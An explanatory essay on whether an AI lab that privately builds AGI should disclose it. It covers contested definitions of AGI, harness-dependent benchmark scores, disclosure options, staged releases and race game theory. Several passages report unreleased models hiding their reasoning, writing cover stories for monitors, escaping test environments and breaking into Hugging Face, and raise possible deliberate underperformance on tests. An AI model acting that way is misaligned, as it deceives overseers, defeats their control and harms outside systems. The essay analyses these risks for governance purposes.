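# Should a lab that has privately built AGI publish its results?

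## The situation, and how a lab would know it was in it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, though people disagree about how skilled and how broad the system must be. Several companies intend to build AGI, and they train and test their models privately before releasing them. The first people to know that AGI exists will therefore probably be a small group of employees at one company, and they will have to decide whom to tell.

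The lab would be deciding with very little information. As far as the team could judge, the system would do nearly everything their own colleagues do. Officials might know nothing about it. Rivals might be two years or two weeks behind, and the team could only guess which, because rivals keep unreleased models too. Publishing would be irreversible, because every competitor and state would learn that someone had built AGI, and perhaps something about how. Silence would also have a lasting effect, though it looks cautious because the lab could still publish later. Outsiders would lose time they could have used to check the team's judgement and prepare for what is coming.

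A lab would also make heavy use of a secret system. Developers use their models, even unreleased ones, for their own work (internal deployment), and at an AI company much of that work is AI research. This can eventually lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI expects AI doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within the next few years. In September 2026 the company said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Its competitor Anthropic filed a prospectus that autumn before selling shares to the public, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan. The system's alignment, the degree to which it reliably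 pursues what its developers intend, therefore matters even if no customer ever uses it, because a badly aligned system that helps build its successor could pass on the fault.

### Three definitions and one system

Before deciding what to do about its AGI, the team has to know that it has one. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that AGI has no agreed definition to check against, and many of the existing definitions come from the companies that build the models.

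OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale of levels in 2023. The lowest is "Emerging", which *AGI*, a briefing from the AI capabilities evaluator METR, equates with unskilled humans on non-physical tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives the higher levels. A "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, sets a much higher bar in the group's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, reserving the term for a system "at least as good as the best human" at every cognitive task, skill and job.

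A hypothetical system shows how much these differ. Suppose a lab tests its model on 1,000 kinds of cognitive work. The model beats the median skilled professional on 850 of them, beats nine in ten professionals on 400, and does worse than a beginner on 30. It can work unattended for days.

The model is Competent AGI on DeepMind's scale if "most tasks" means more than half, but it falls short of Expert. It probably meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, provided that those 850 kinds of work make up most paid work and that physical labour doesn't count. The charter leaves open whether physical labour counts. The model fails Kokotajlo's standard, and would fail even without the 30 embarrassing tasks, because one job at which the best human still beats it is enough to disqualify it.

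Suppose the model keeps all its scores but now needs a person to approve each step. DeepMind's classification would not change, because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) explains, its ladder grades autonomy separately from performance and generality. But the model would no longer meet OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to be "highly autonomous". The lab's chief executive could therefore truthfully say either that the lab has AGI or that it does not, depending on the definition used.

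The 30 bad tasks are realistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an objection to the idea of an arrival date: AI capabilities grow unevenly, so a system may write expert code but fail at elementary physical reasoning, and nobody has agreed on how to combine such uneven abilities into one overall measure. A definition that demands *all* tasks avoids this objection, but no system will meet it until its last weakness is gone, and by then the system may have been far beyond human level at nearly everything else for quite a while.

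One response is to score systems numerically. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard, scores a system on a range of human cognitive abilities and combines the results into a percentage, with 100% as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Those scores are now out of date, but the method has a problem that applies to newer models too. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an arithmetic mean lets strong abilities make up for weak ones. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on a tenth, such as forming lasting memories, would average 90%, but most people would hesitate to call it nine-tenths of a general intelligence. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) relays a related criticism of DeepMind's ladder, that it treats a system as either "narrow" or "general", with no steps between.

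Who controls the standard for measuring AGI matters even more when the lab is secretive. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that DeepMind's framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or its choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to DeepMind. A company that measures itself in private, against a standard it can change, can easily reach the conclusion it wants.

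### How close companies have come

The nearest real case became public on 24 November 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates contributed to her account. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can release such models safely. Some insiders think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models altogether. Another debate is whether to keep future frontier models, those at or near the highest capability any developer has reached, for internal deployment only, perhaps with limited outside access through specialised products.

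The sources also describe models that are difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that hide their reasoning or write cover stories for the people monitoring them.

Mills's account relies on unnamed sources, and she gives no test results that an outsider could check. Employees who want a slowdown have a reason to talk to a reporter, as does anyone who wants the next model to sound extraordinary. Still, other evidence supports some of the story. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed in September that an unreleased model stronger than its flagship had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Neither company denied having stronger models in house in the replies that Mills prints. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal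 doesn't make it safe". The existence of much stronger private models is therefore close to established, but the public has little evidence beyond the unnamed sources of how dangerous they are.

Mills also writes that the internal models have yet to reach the point at which AI far surpasses human intellect in virtually every field. That is the usual bar for superintelligence, and it is higher than all three definitions of AGI. A model could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter, or even Kokotajlo's standard, and still fall short of it. So the report leaves open whether either company already has AGI.

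The real situation also differs from the imagined one in that outsiders know these models exist but have no measure of what they can do. Kokotajlo guesses, without offering data, that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it, and he expects leaders to lengthen that gap once they have AGI. The November report also shows how a lab can lose control over whether to publish. Within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, members of Congress were calling for oversight, and one said that the public deserved to hear from the employees directly.

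### One model, two scores

The best recent evidence on how far to trust a team's belief that it has AGI comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026 with talk of an "AGI era". Outsiders could test Astra because it was public.

The test that drew the most attention was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal, and plan. Humans can solve all of the games. To play, a language model needs a harness, which is software that passes it the state of the game, returns its moves, and controls what information it keeps between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the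 model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

Astra's best scores on the same set of games, released on the same day, were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter. The adapter result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter and 35.2% in the Standard harness. Raising the effort to "low" in the Standard harness gave 17.5%, so more reasoning did not reliably raise the score.

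ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the fair comparison between companies and believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Astra falls well short of that standard. There is also a case for using the adapter, since a person playing a game keeps her train of thought between moves. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI on the basis of either score, even though Astra, with the adapter, needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it had said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect result would not prove that ability. The games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world.

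People repeated the number more often than its caveats. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparison was between two different tests. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived, according to Revell's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' after OpenAI unveils GPT-6* (2026). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reported that this was his second such announcement of the year. Astra had been trained on more than 100,000 of his company's chips. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the era of AGI was beginning but let his audience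 decide whether Astra, its predecessor or its successor marked the start. His claim is hard to refute because he didn't specify which model has to qualify. The researcher Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus offered his own ten-point definition and found that Astra met one or two of the points, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived' as OpenAI unveils GPT 6* (2026).

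A lab can just as easily make the opposite mistake and underrate its system. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published five weeks before Astra's release, described the company's puzzlement at Sol's low scores. Sol had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics, yet in one of the games no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. With retained reasoning and compression switched on, Sol solved all six levels. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's later results with Astra also suggest that memory settings alone can hide most of what a model can do. A team that tests its secret system with a poor harness could therefore have AGI and mistake it for a disappointing upgrade.

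### A contract that once turned on the word

For years, a lot of money depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the terms. In 2019, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its "pre-AGI" technologies, and Microsoft's commercial rights were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's definition of AGI is too vague to settle a dispute over that much money. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had privately agreed on another test, under which OpenAI would have AGI once its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying that test to a secret system would have required estimating how much profit a product could generate when it was not for sale.

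In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure for declaring AGI. OpenAI could still declare it, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The companies confirmed in February 2026 that these terms still held.

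Two months later, Microsoft and OpenAI appear to have dropped the AGI provisions from their agreement. Under the terms announced on 27 April (Microsoft, 2026), Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Quartz (2026) took that phrase to mean that Microsoft no longer needs to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI, and The Decoder reported that the clause was gone. Willison reached the same conclusion but added "as far as I can tell". His caution is reasonable, because the companies published only a summary of the terms and Microsoft's version doesn't mention AGI.

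The old terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute it, which is presumably why they wanted a panel. Ending those terms removes a motive for a false claim, but also an occasion on which independent experts would have had to examine the system. OpenAI's charter still promises that it will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival that hid its progress would never trigger the promise.

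### False claims and missed ones

A team can mistake an ordinary model for AGI or AGI for an ordinary model. Let *p* be the team's probability that its system is AGI, *M* the harm from treating AGI as an ordinary model, and *F* the harm from treating an ordinary model as AGI. The team should act as if the system were AGI when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If *M* is 99 times *F*, that threshold is 1%. If *M* and *F* are equal, it is 50%.

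How sure a lab must be that it has built AGI before acting depends on the action. The threshold should be low for precautions inside the company, such as cutting the system's permissions or watching it more closely. If the alarm is false, these precautions delay work by some weeks. If the team misses a real AGI, a system as able as its own staff has wide access to the company's computers and works on its successor under safeguards meant for a weaker system. The team therefore doesn't need to agree on a definition of AGI before taking these precautions.

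A low threshold for taking precautions does not imply a low threshold for announcing publicly. A false announcement could push rivals to skimp on safety in pursuit of something that does not exist, though Kokotajlo doubts that they could go much faster, and it would make the next warning easier to ignore. *M* is also no longer clearly a harm in this case, because people dispute whether the world would be better off knowing about a real AGI.

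For the same reason, the team should base its security precautions on the best score anyone can get out of the system, which is 99.9% for Astra. Any claim it makes to the public should be defensible on the neutral test, where Astra got 62.7%. Even the higher score may be too low for a model that can mislead its monitors, as Mills's sources say some now do, because such a model might also underperform on purpose.

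A company that wants investors or customers has a motive to claim AGI too early, and one that fears a shutdown has a motive to claim it too late. Kokotajlo expects project leaders to have that fear. A demanding definition of AGI would suit them, because an uneven system will always fail at some task. Outsiders corrected the public claims about Astra within days because they could run the model themselves, which they couldn't do with a secret model.

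The lab could partly remedy this by writing down beforehand which capabilities would change its conduct, without using the word AGI. It could ask whether the system can do most of the lab's research unattended, whether the people monitoring it can still follow its reasoning, and whether it stays inside its test environment. The record on that last question is already poor. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment in the summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Mills, unreleased models were responsible.

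## What can be disclosed, and to whom

A lab deciding whether to publish its AGI faces many smaller choices about what to disclose and to whom. It could announce only that the system exists. It could let a few outsiders test the system under a confidentiality agreement. It could also publish a theorem that the system proved, without naming the system.

The lab can disclose or withhold at least nine things: the system's existence, evidence of what it can do, what it has produced, the method used to build it, its weights, access to it, the techniques that keep it safe, the times those techniques failed, and the lab's plans for it. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Giving users access discloses much less, because they send requests to a model the lab still controls, and the lab can cut them off.

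The main audiences are evaluators, rival labs, the home government, other governments and the public. The nine objects that could be disclosed and these five audiences make 45 combinations, but the choices depend on one another. For example, anyone who receives the weights can also use the system and measure it, and anything disclosed to the public also reaches the other four audiences. Private disclosures can leak, since an evaluator may later join a rival lab and foreign spies may read what a lab tells its own government.

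The audiences also need different things. An evaluator needs to test the system closely but can often do so without knowing how the lab built it. A rival would benefit most from the method, which the lab has most reason to withhold. But the lab may want the rival to have its safety techniques, because an accident at a careless competitor could hurt everyone. A foreign government will probably care most about what the lab and its home government intend to do before rivals catch up.

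### Bostrom's analysis of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked which kinds of openness would be good for the world. He judged each kind by its effect on the control problem (how to align an advanced AI system) and the political problem (how to get the people who hold such a system to use it for the common good). His categories cover most of the nine objects, but he wrote before the current generation of models and did not assess weights separately.

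| What the lab discloses | What the recipient gets | Bostrom's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Existence of the system | Knowledge that AGI is possible and that somebody has it | Mixed, since this is a fact about capability |
| Evidence of capability | A measure of the system's strength | Mixed |
| Outputs | Proofs, programs or designs that work without the system | No separate judgement |
| Method | Help in building a similar system | Good in the near term, doubtful late in a race |
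| Weights | The system itself, given enough chips | No separate judgement |
| Access | Use of the system on the lab's terms | No separate judgement |
| Safety techniques | Ways to control similar systems | Good, if little else leaks |
| Safety failures | Warning of what can go wrong | Good, as information about risk |
| Plans and goals | Reasons for trust or alarm | Generally good |

In the near term Bostrom favours almost every kind of openness. Code and ideas cost next to nothing to copy, so sharing them spreads useful technology. His doubts about sharing source code and science concern the last stage of a race to superintelligence. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks and it may be unable to pause. Bostrom imagines a control method that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system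 works. A lab with an eight-month lead could finish that work and still be ahead. If publishing its method cut the lead to three months, the lab would have to skip half of the work or let someone else pass it. The same pressure applies to safety measures that make a system slower or weaker. Only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept, at least for a while, a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

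Openness about code has the long-term benefit of making a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI. Bostrom takes this seriously, but still thinks the effects of a closer race on the political problem are probably negative overall if the aim is to minimise existential risk. He argues that coordination would be harder in a world with many independent holders of advanced AI, and that some future technology might favour attack over defence so strongly that a single reckless holder could cause a catastrophe. A reader who fears concentrated power more than failed coordination could accept each step of his analysis and reach the opposite conclusion.

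Whether to publish code also depends on timing. Findings published long before the critical stage will have spread by then anyway, so early openness has little downside. A lab could therefore start open and become closed later, as several have done. But Bostrom points out that openness a lab can reverse is not a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI. A lab that already has AGI has reached the critical stage, so his argument for early openness no longer applies.

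Openness about capability is harder to judge. It lets governments and citizens prepare, and it could direct money to safety work when the danger is close, but it might also make rivals race harder. Bostrom adds that it makes nationalisation more likely, because officials can see when and where to step in, whereas openness about code makes nationalisation less likely, because it leaves less for them to seize. A lab could try to tell only the audiences it considers constructive. According to Bostrom, technocrats worry that a wide public debate would be heated and uninformed, while supporters of direct democracy object to leaving the matter to programmers, executives and officials.

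Safety techniques are the easiest case for disclosure. Bostrom argues that a team can fool itself about safety more easily than about capability, because it quickly finds out whether a system works but gets much less feedback on whether it is safe. Outside experts can correct that bias. They may also care more about safety as a public good than insiders who profit from the system's performance.

His one condition is that openness about safety should not reveal too much else, but reports of safety failures often do. A full account of how a model escaped its test environment is also evidence of how well the model can break into computers, and an attacker might learn from it. The lab could give evaluators the full account and the public a shorter one, but then the public would have to trust the lab's editing.

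Openness about goals helps because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to cut corners to beat it. But stated goals are easy to fake, since a lab with bad intentions would also publish reassuring ones. Cross-holdings of stock and joint research ventures, which Bostrom lists among the ways to align developers' interests, are harder to fake.

### What rivals learn from the bare fact

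A lab that publishes only the sentence "we have built AGI" still reveals that AGI can be built. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) classifies the ways true information can do harm. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, and a model's weights and training code would belong in this category. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, makes someone else more likely to try to copy it and succeed.

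Announcing that AGI exists can prompt a government to build its own, even if the lab reveals nothing about how to do it. Suppose that a government values AGI at $200 billion, expects a crash programme to cost $50 billion, and gives the programme a 10% chance of success. The expected return is $20 billion, which is less than the cost, so the government doesn't start. Then a lab announces that it has AGI, and the government raises its estimate to 40%. The expected return is now $80 billion, and the programme goes ahead.

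News that a lab has built AGI might have little effect on a company that was already spending as fast as it could. If the company's estimate that AGI is feasible rises from 70% to 90%, it carries on as before. The idea hazard is therefore greatest when the news reaches those who are undecided, and in 2026 they are more likely to be governments than leading AI companies. The companies might still learn something valuable from a hint about the method. Researchers have published thousands of ideas for improving AI, and a hint about which one worked would save rivals from trying the others. Bostrom calls this an attention hazard, because the harm comes from pointing to information that was already available.

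A lab can also draw attention by suddenly ceasing to publish or canceling a product without explanation, because its rivals will wonder why. Bostrom warns that attempts at secrecy sometimes make people look harder.

### The Smyth Report

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed that the United States had an atomic bomb, and the government had to decide what else to disclose. Six days later, on 12 August 1945, it released a history of the bomb project by Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on it. Smyth explained fission and chain reactions and described the main methods the project had used to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. He left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering, as well as implosion, the technique used in the Nagasaki bomb.

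The project's security rules let Smyth include facts that competent scientists could work out from what they already knew and the fact that the project had succeeded. The officials who wrote those rules understood the idea hazard. After Hiroshima, physicists everywhere knew that a bomb was possible, and some of the remaining secrets had lost their value.

Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues in *Restricted Data* (2021) that releasing the Smyth Report was partly a security measure. Thousands of scientists and reporters wanted to talk about the bomb. They could discuss what was in the report but had to keep quiet about the rest.

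The Soviet project already had better sources than Smyth's account. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts how Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb before its first test. But few people in the Soviet Union could see intelligence material. A Russian publisher printed about 30,000 copies of Smyth's account early in 1946, so ordinary engineers and scientists could learn which production methods had worked on an industrial scale. The account thus gave the Soviet project confirmation and a textbook it could hand to staff without exposing its spies.

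An attempt to withdraw a published fact probably made the disclosure worse. The first printing of the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, mentioned that an unforeseen poisoning effect from fission products had almost stopped the plutonium reactors at Hanford. Princeton University Press's edition left this out, but the Russian translation included it. Someone in Moscow had evidently compared the two editions, and the deletion would have shown them which sentence the Americans regretted publishing.

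It is impossible to say how many months Smyth's account saved the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, copied the Nagasaki design using details from spies. Publishing the general science while withholding the engineering may also protect an AI lab less well than it protected the bomb project. Anyone who read Smyth still had to build enormous plants, but a rival AI company already owns the chips, so a general description of the method might help it much more.

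### Proofs from private models

A lab can also publish what its system produces without releasing the system. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 families. Most results came from one fixed procedure and on average used as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service.

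OpenAI announced in September that the model had solved more than 100 open problems, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't check the claim without proofs. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians then asked AI companies to publish results promptly, disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and avoid turning discoveries into marketing. OpenAI partly followed this advice, giving the number of problems attempted, estimates of the computing used and abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families. It withheld the prompts and the model's name, according to IBTimes' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

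Mathematicians had confirmed only part of this collection by mid-October. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People must check the rest, which is slow, and OpenAI warned that these results could contain errors. At the time of release, IBTimes found no confirmation of some major claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem in theoretical computer science.

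Verification went much faster for the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude, the company's AI model, had proved it. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem was exactly the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib states it, and several proof checkers accepted every step. The checkers worked on an inert copy in case the original files, most of which no human has read, contained malicious code.

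The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so the listing is little evidence of whether the proof is right. But few mathematicians understand the argument yet. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that he expected the proof to satisfy him but still had to work through it.

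A formal proof is unusually convenient for a secretive lab to publish because outsiders can check it completely without using the model or knowing how the lab trained it. They can't do this with a private benchmark score. The proof shows that the model, together with anyone who helped it, can do at least this much. OpenAI's figures show more, because the number of problems attempted gives a rough success rate and the computing estimate shows roughly how much computing each result takes. These figures create an idea hazard, because a rival learns from them that a model can do research mathematics in a few hours per result.

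The published proofs don't show how much Claude contributed. Alpöge credits it with the decisive progress near the end, but outsiders have only his account. IBTimes' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that he did not say which version of Claude he used. If that version was on sale to the public, thousands of customers already have a similar ability. If it was unreleased, the proof is evidence of a gap between what Anthropic has and what everyone else can use. A correct proof is also no evidence about whether the model obeys instructions or stays inside its test environment, so a lab that published only its system's discoveries would show what the system can do but disclose nothing about its alignment.

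According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alpöge finished the proof late on a Sunday, days before Anthropic's share sale, and asked the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he could announce it. He announced it on Friday, the day after the sale. Investors bought the company's first public shares unaware of a historic result that a small group had known about since Sunday.

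### The limited releases of Mythos Preview and Argon

Staged release, in which a lab gives a small group access first and widens it later, falls between showing outputs and selling a product. The practice goes back to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019. In 2026 companies used it for models that could find and exploit weaknesses in software.

In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited it to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity programme. Google was one of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*, and Google's cloud platform offered the model privately to some of its customers. Anthropic gave a direct competitor access to a model it withheld from the public. That makes sense if the aim is to repair widely used software, because Google maintains much of it.

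On 30 September, Google likewise gave Gemini 4 Argon first to cyber defenders in its Fairwind Program. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets each organisation, limits access to approved teams, and forbids partners to share or resell that access. Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that starting with defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies lets them find and fix weaknesses before new threats arrive. Google said that in early testing Argon found a critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide, which earlier frontier models had missed.

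Google restricted access to Argon but publicized its capabilities. On the day of the announcement, it published prices and benchmark results. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* listed a score of 68.9% on a test of paid professional work, compared with 63.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Rivals therefore learned what score they had to beat, while most outsiders had no way to check the figure. A company that wanted to avoid provoking a race would have given independent testers access before advertising the score.

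The restriction was also brief. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Google said it would use early testers' feedback to strengthen Argon's safeguards before widening access, and that its chief AI architect wrote that safe release "requires a phased approach". Thirteen days later, Google released the model to paying customers worldwide. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* describes the launch as part of Google's attempt to regain ground after months of delays. Thirteen days may have been enough to strengthen the safeguards, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether Google chose the date because the safeguards were ready or because of competition.

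Even after the general release, Google gives customers a version of Argon with guardrails, which should refuse to help with cyberattacks, while vetted defenders get a version without them. Google said it would admit hundreds more partners to the vetted group. The defenders' advantage can therefore last beyond the thirteen days, provided attackers don't find a way round the guardrails.

AGI would fit this model less well. In cybersecurity, the first users are fairly clear, because some people need to patch software before attackers find the flaws. A system that can do nearly all cognitive work has no such obvious first users. Safety researchers would be a reasonable choice, and a lab could bring some of them inside as embedded evaluators, with access like that of its own employees. Staged release also controls only what outsiders do with a model. Anthropic and Google could use Mythos Preview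 and Argon for their own research from the beginning.

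## How knowledge of rivals' progress changes the risks developers take

When Google published Argon's benchmark scores, its competitors learned how far ahead or behind they were. Game theorists have studied whether such knowledge makes a race more dangerous. In a race, developers gain by being first and can go faster by taking less care. The theorists' answers conflict, mostly because they assume different things about how much a small advantage is worth and whether competitors can respond to what they learn.

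### When the best score always wins

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster ruins everyone.

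For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a less capable team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The world then faces an 80% chance of disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's safe AI is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

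The model covers three states of knowledge. In the first, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by the size of the cut divided by µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, where *s* is the safety level that all the teams share. But the cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, and each of the *n* teams has a 1/*n* chance of winning. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), capped at 1.

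If each team knows only its own capability *x*, a strong team is careful because it expects to win anyway, while a weak team takes more risk. With two teams, a team's safety level is *x*/(1 + *e*), again capped at 1.

If everyone knows everything, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader is ahead by *D* and chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the laggard must cut its own safety below *s* − *D*, so winning is worth slightly less than *s* − *D* to the laggard. Conceding is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's chance of success and 1 − *e* is the value the laggard places on that success. The laggard therefore overtakes only if *s* − *D* > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader can choose safety of *D*/*e*, up to 1, without being overtaken, and it has no reason to choose less because it is already winning.

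With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader can choose safety no higher than 0.3 without risking being overtaken, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If it chose 0.4, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be more than 90%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose safety of 0.6. The laggard would get a payoff of 0.3 by conceding and slightly less by overtaking, so it lets the leader win.

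If full safety takes six months, as the control method does in Bostrom's example, a three-month lead is a *D* of 0.5. At maximum enmity, the lab can do only half of the safety work. At an enmity of 0.5, it can do all the work, because its rival values a safe defeat at 0.5 and could win only with a system that has slightly less than a 50% chance of working.

### Why knowing more can be worse

The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

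| What the teams know | *e* = 1, µ = 1 | *e* = 1, µ = 2 | *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues found that development is always safest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own. A team that doesn't know whether it is weak has no special reason to take risks, and it cannot know that a rival is just behind it. They class the danger of such knowledge as one of Bostrom's information hazards.

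Whether a team should know its rivals' capabilities as well as its own is less clear. When µ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners, and public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous. If teams know only their own capabilities, the winner takes big risks only when it is weak, so every other team must be weak too. With two teams, the chance of this falls as 1/µ². If capabilities are public, the winner takes big risks whenever the second team is close behind, however strong they both are, and the chance of a close race falls only as 1/µ. But when enmity and µ are both low, as in the table's last column, public knowledge is safer.

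Adding teams makes the race more dangerous when no team knows any team's capabilities, even its own, and when every team knows them all. With *e* = 1 and µ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% without any knowledge of capabilities. With full knowledge, it raises the risk from 67% to 83%, because the top two teams are likely to be closer together. When teams know only their own capabilities, extra teams can slightly reduce the risk if skill matters enough, because a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

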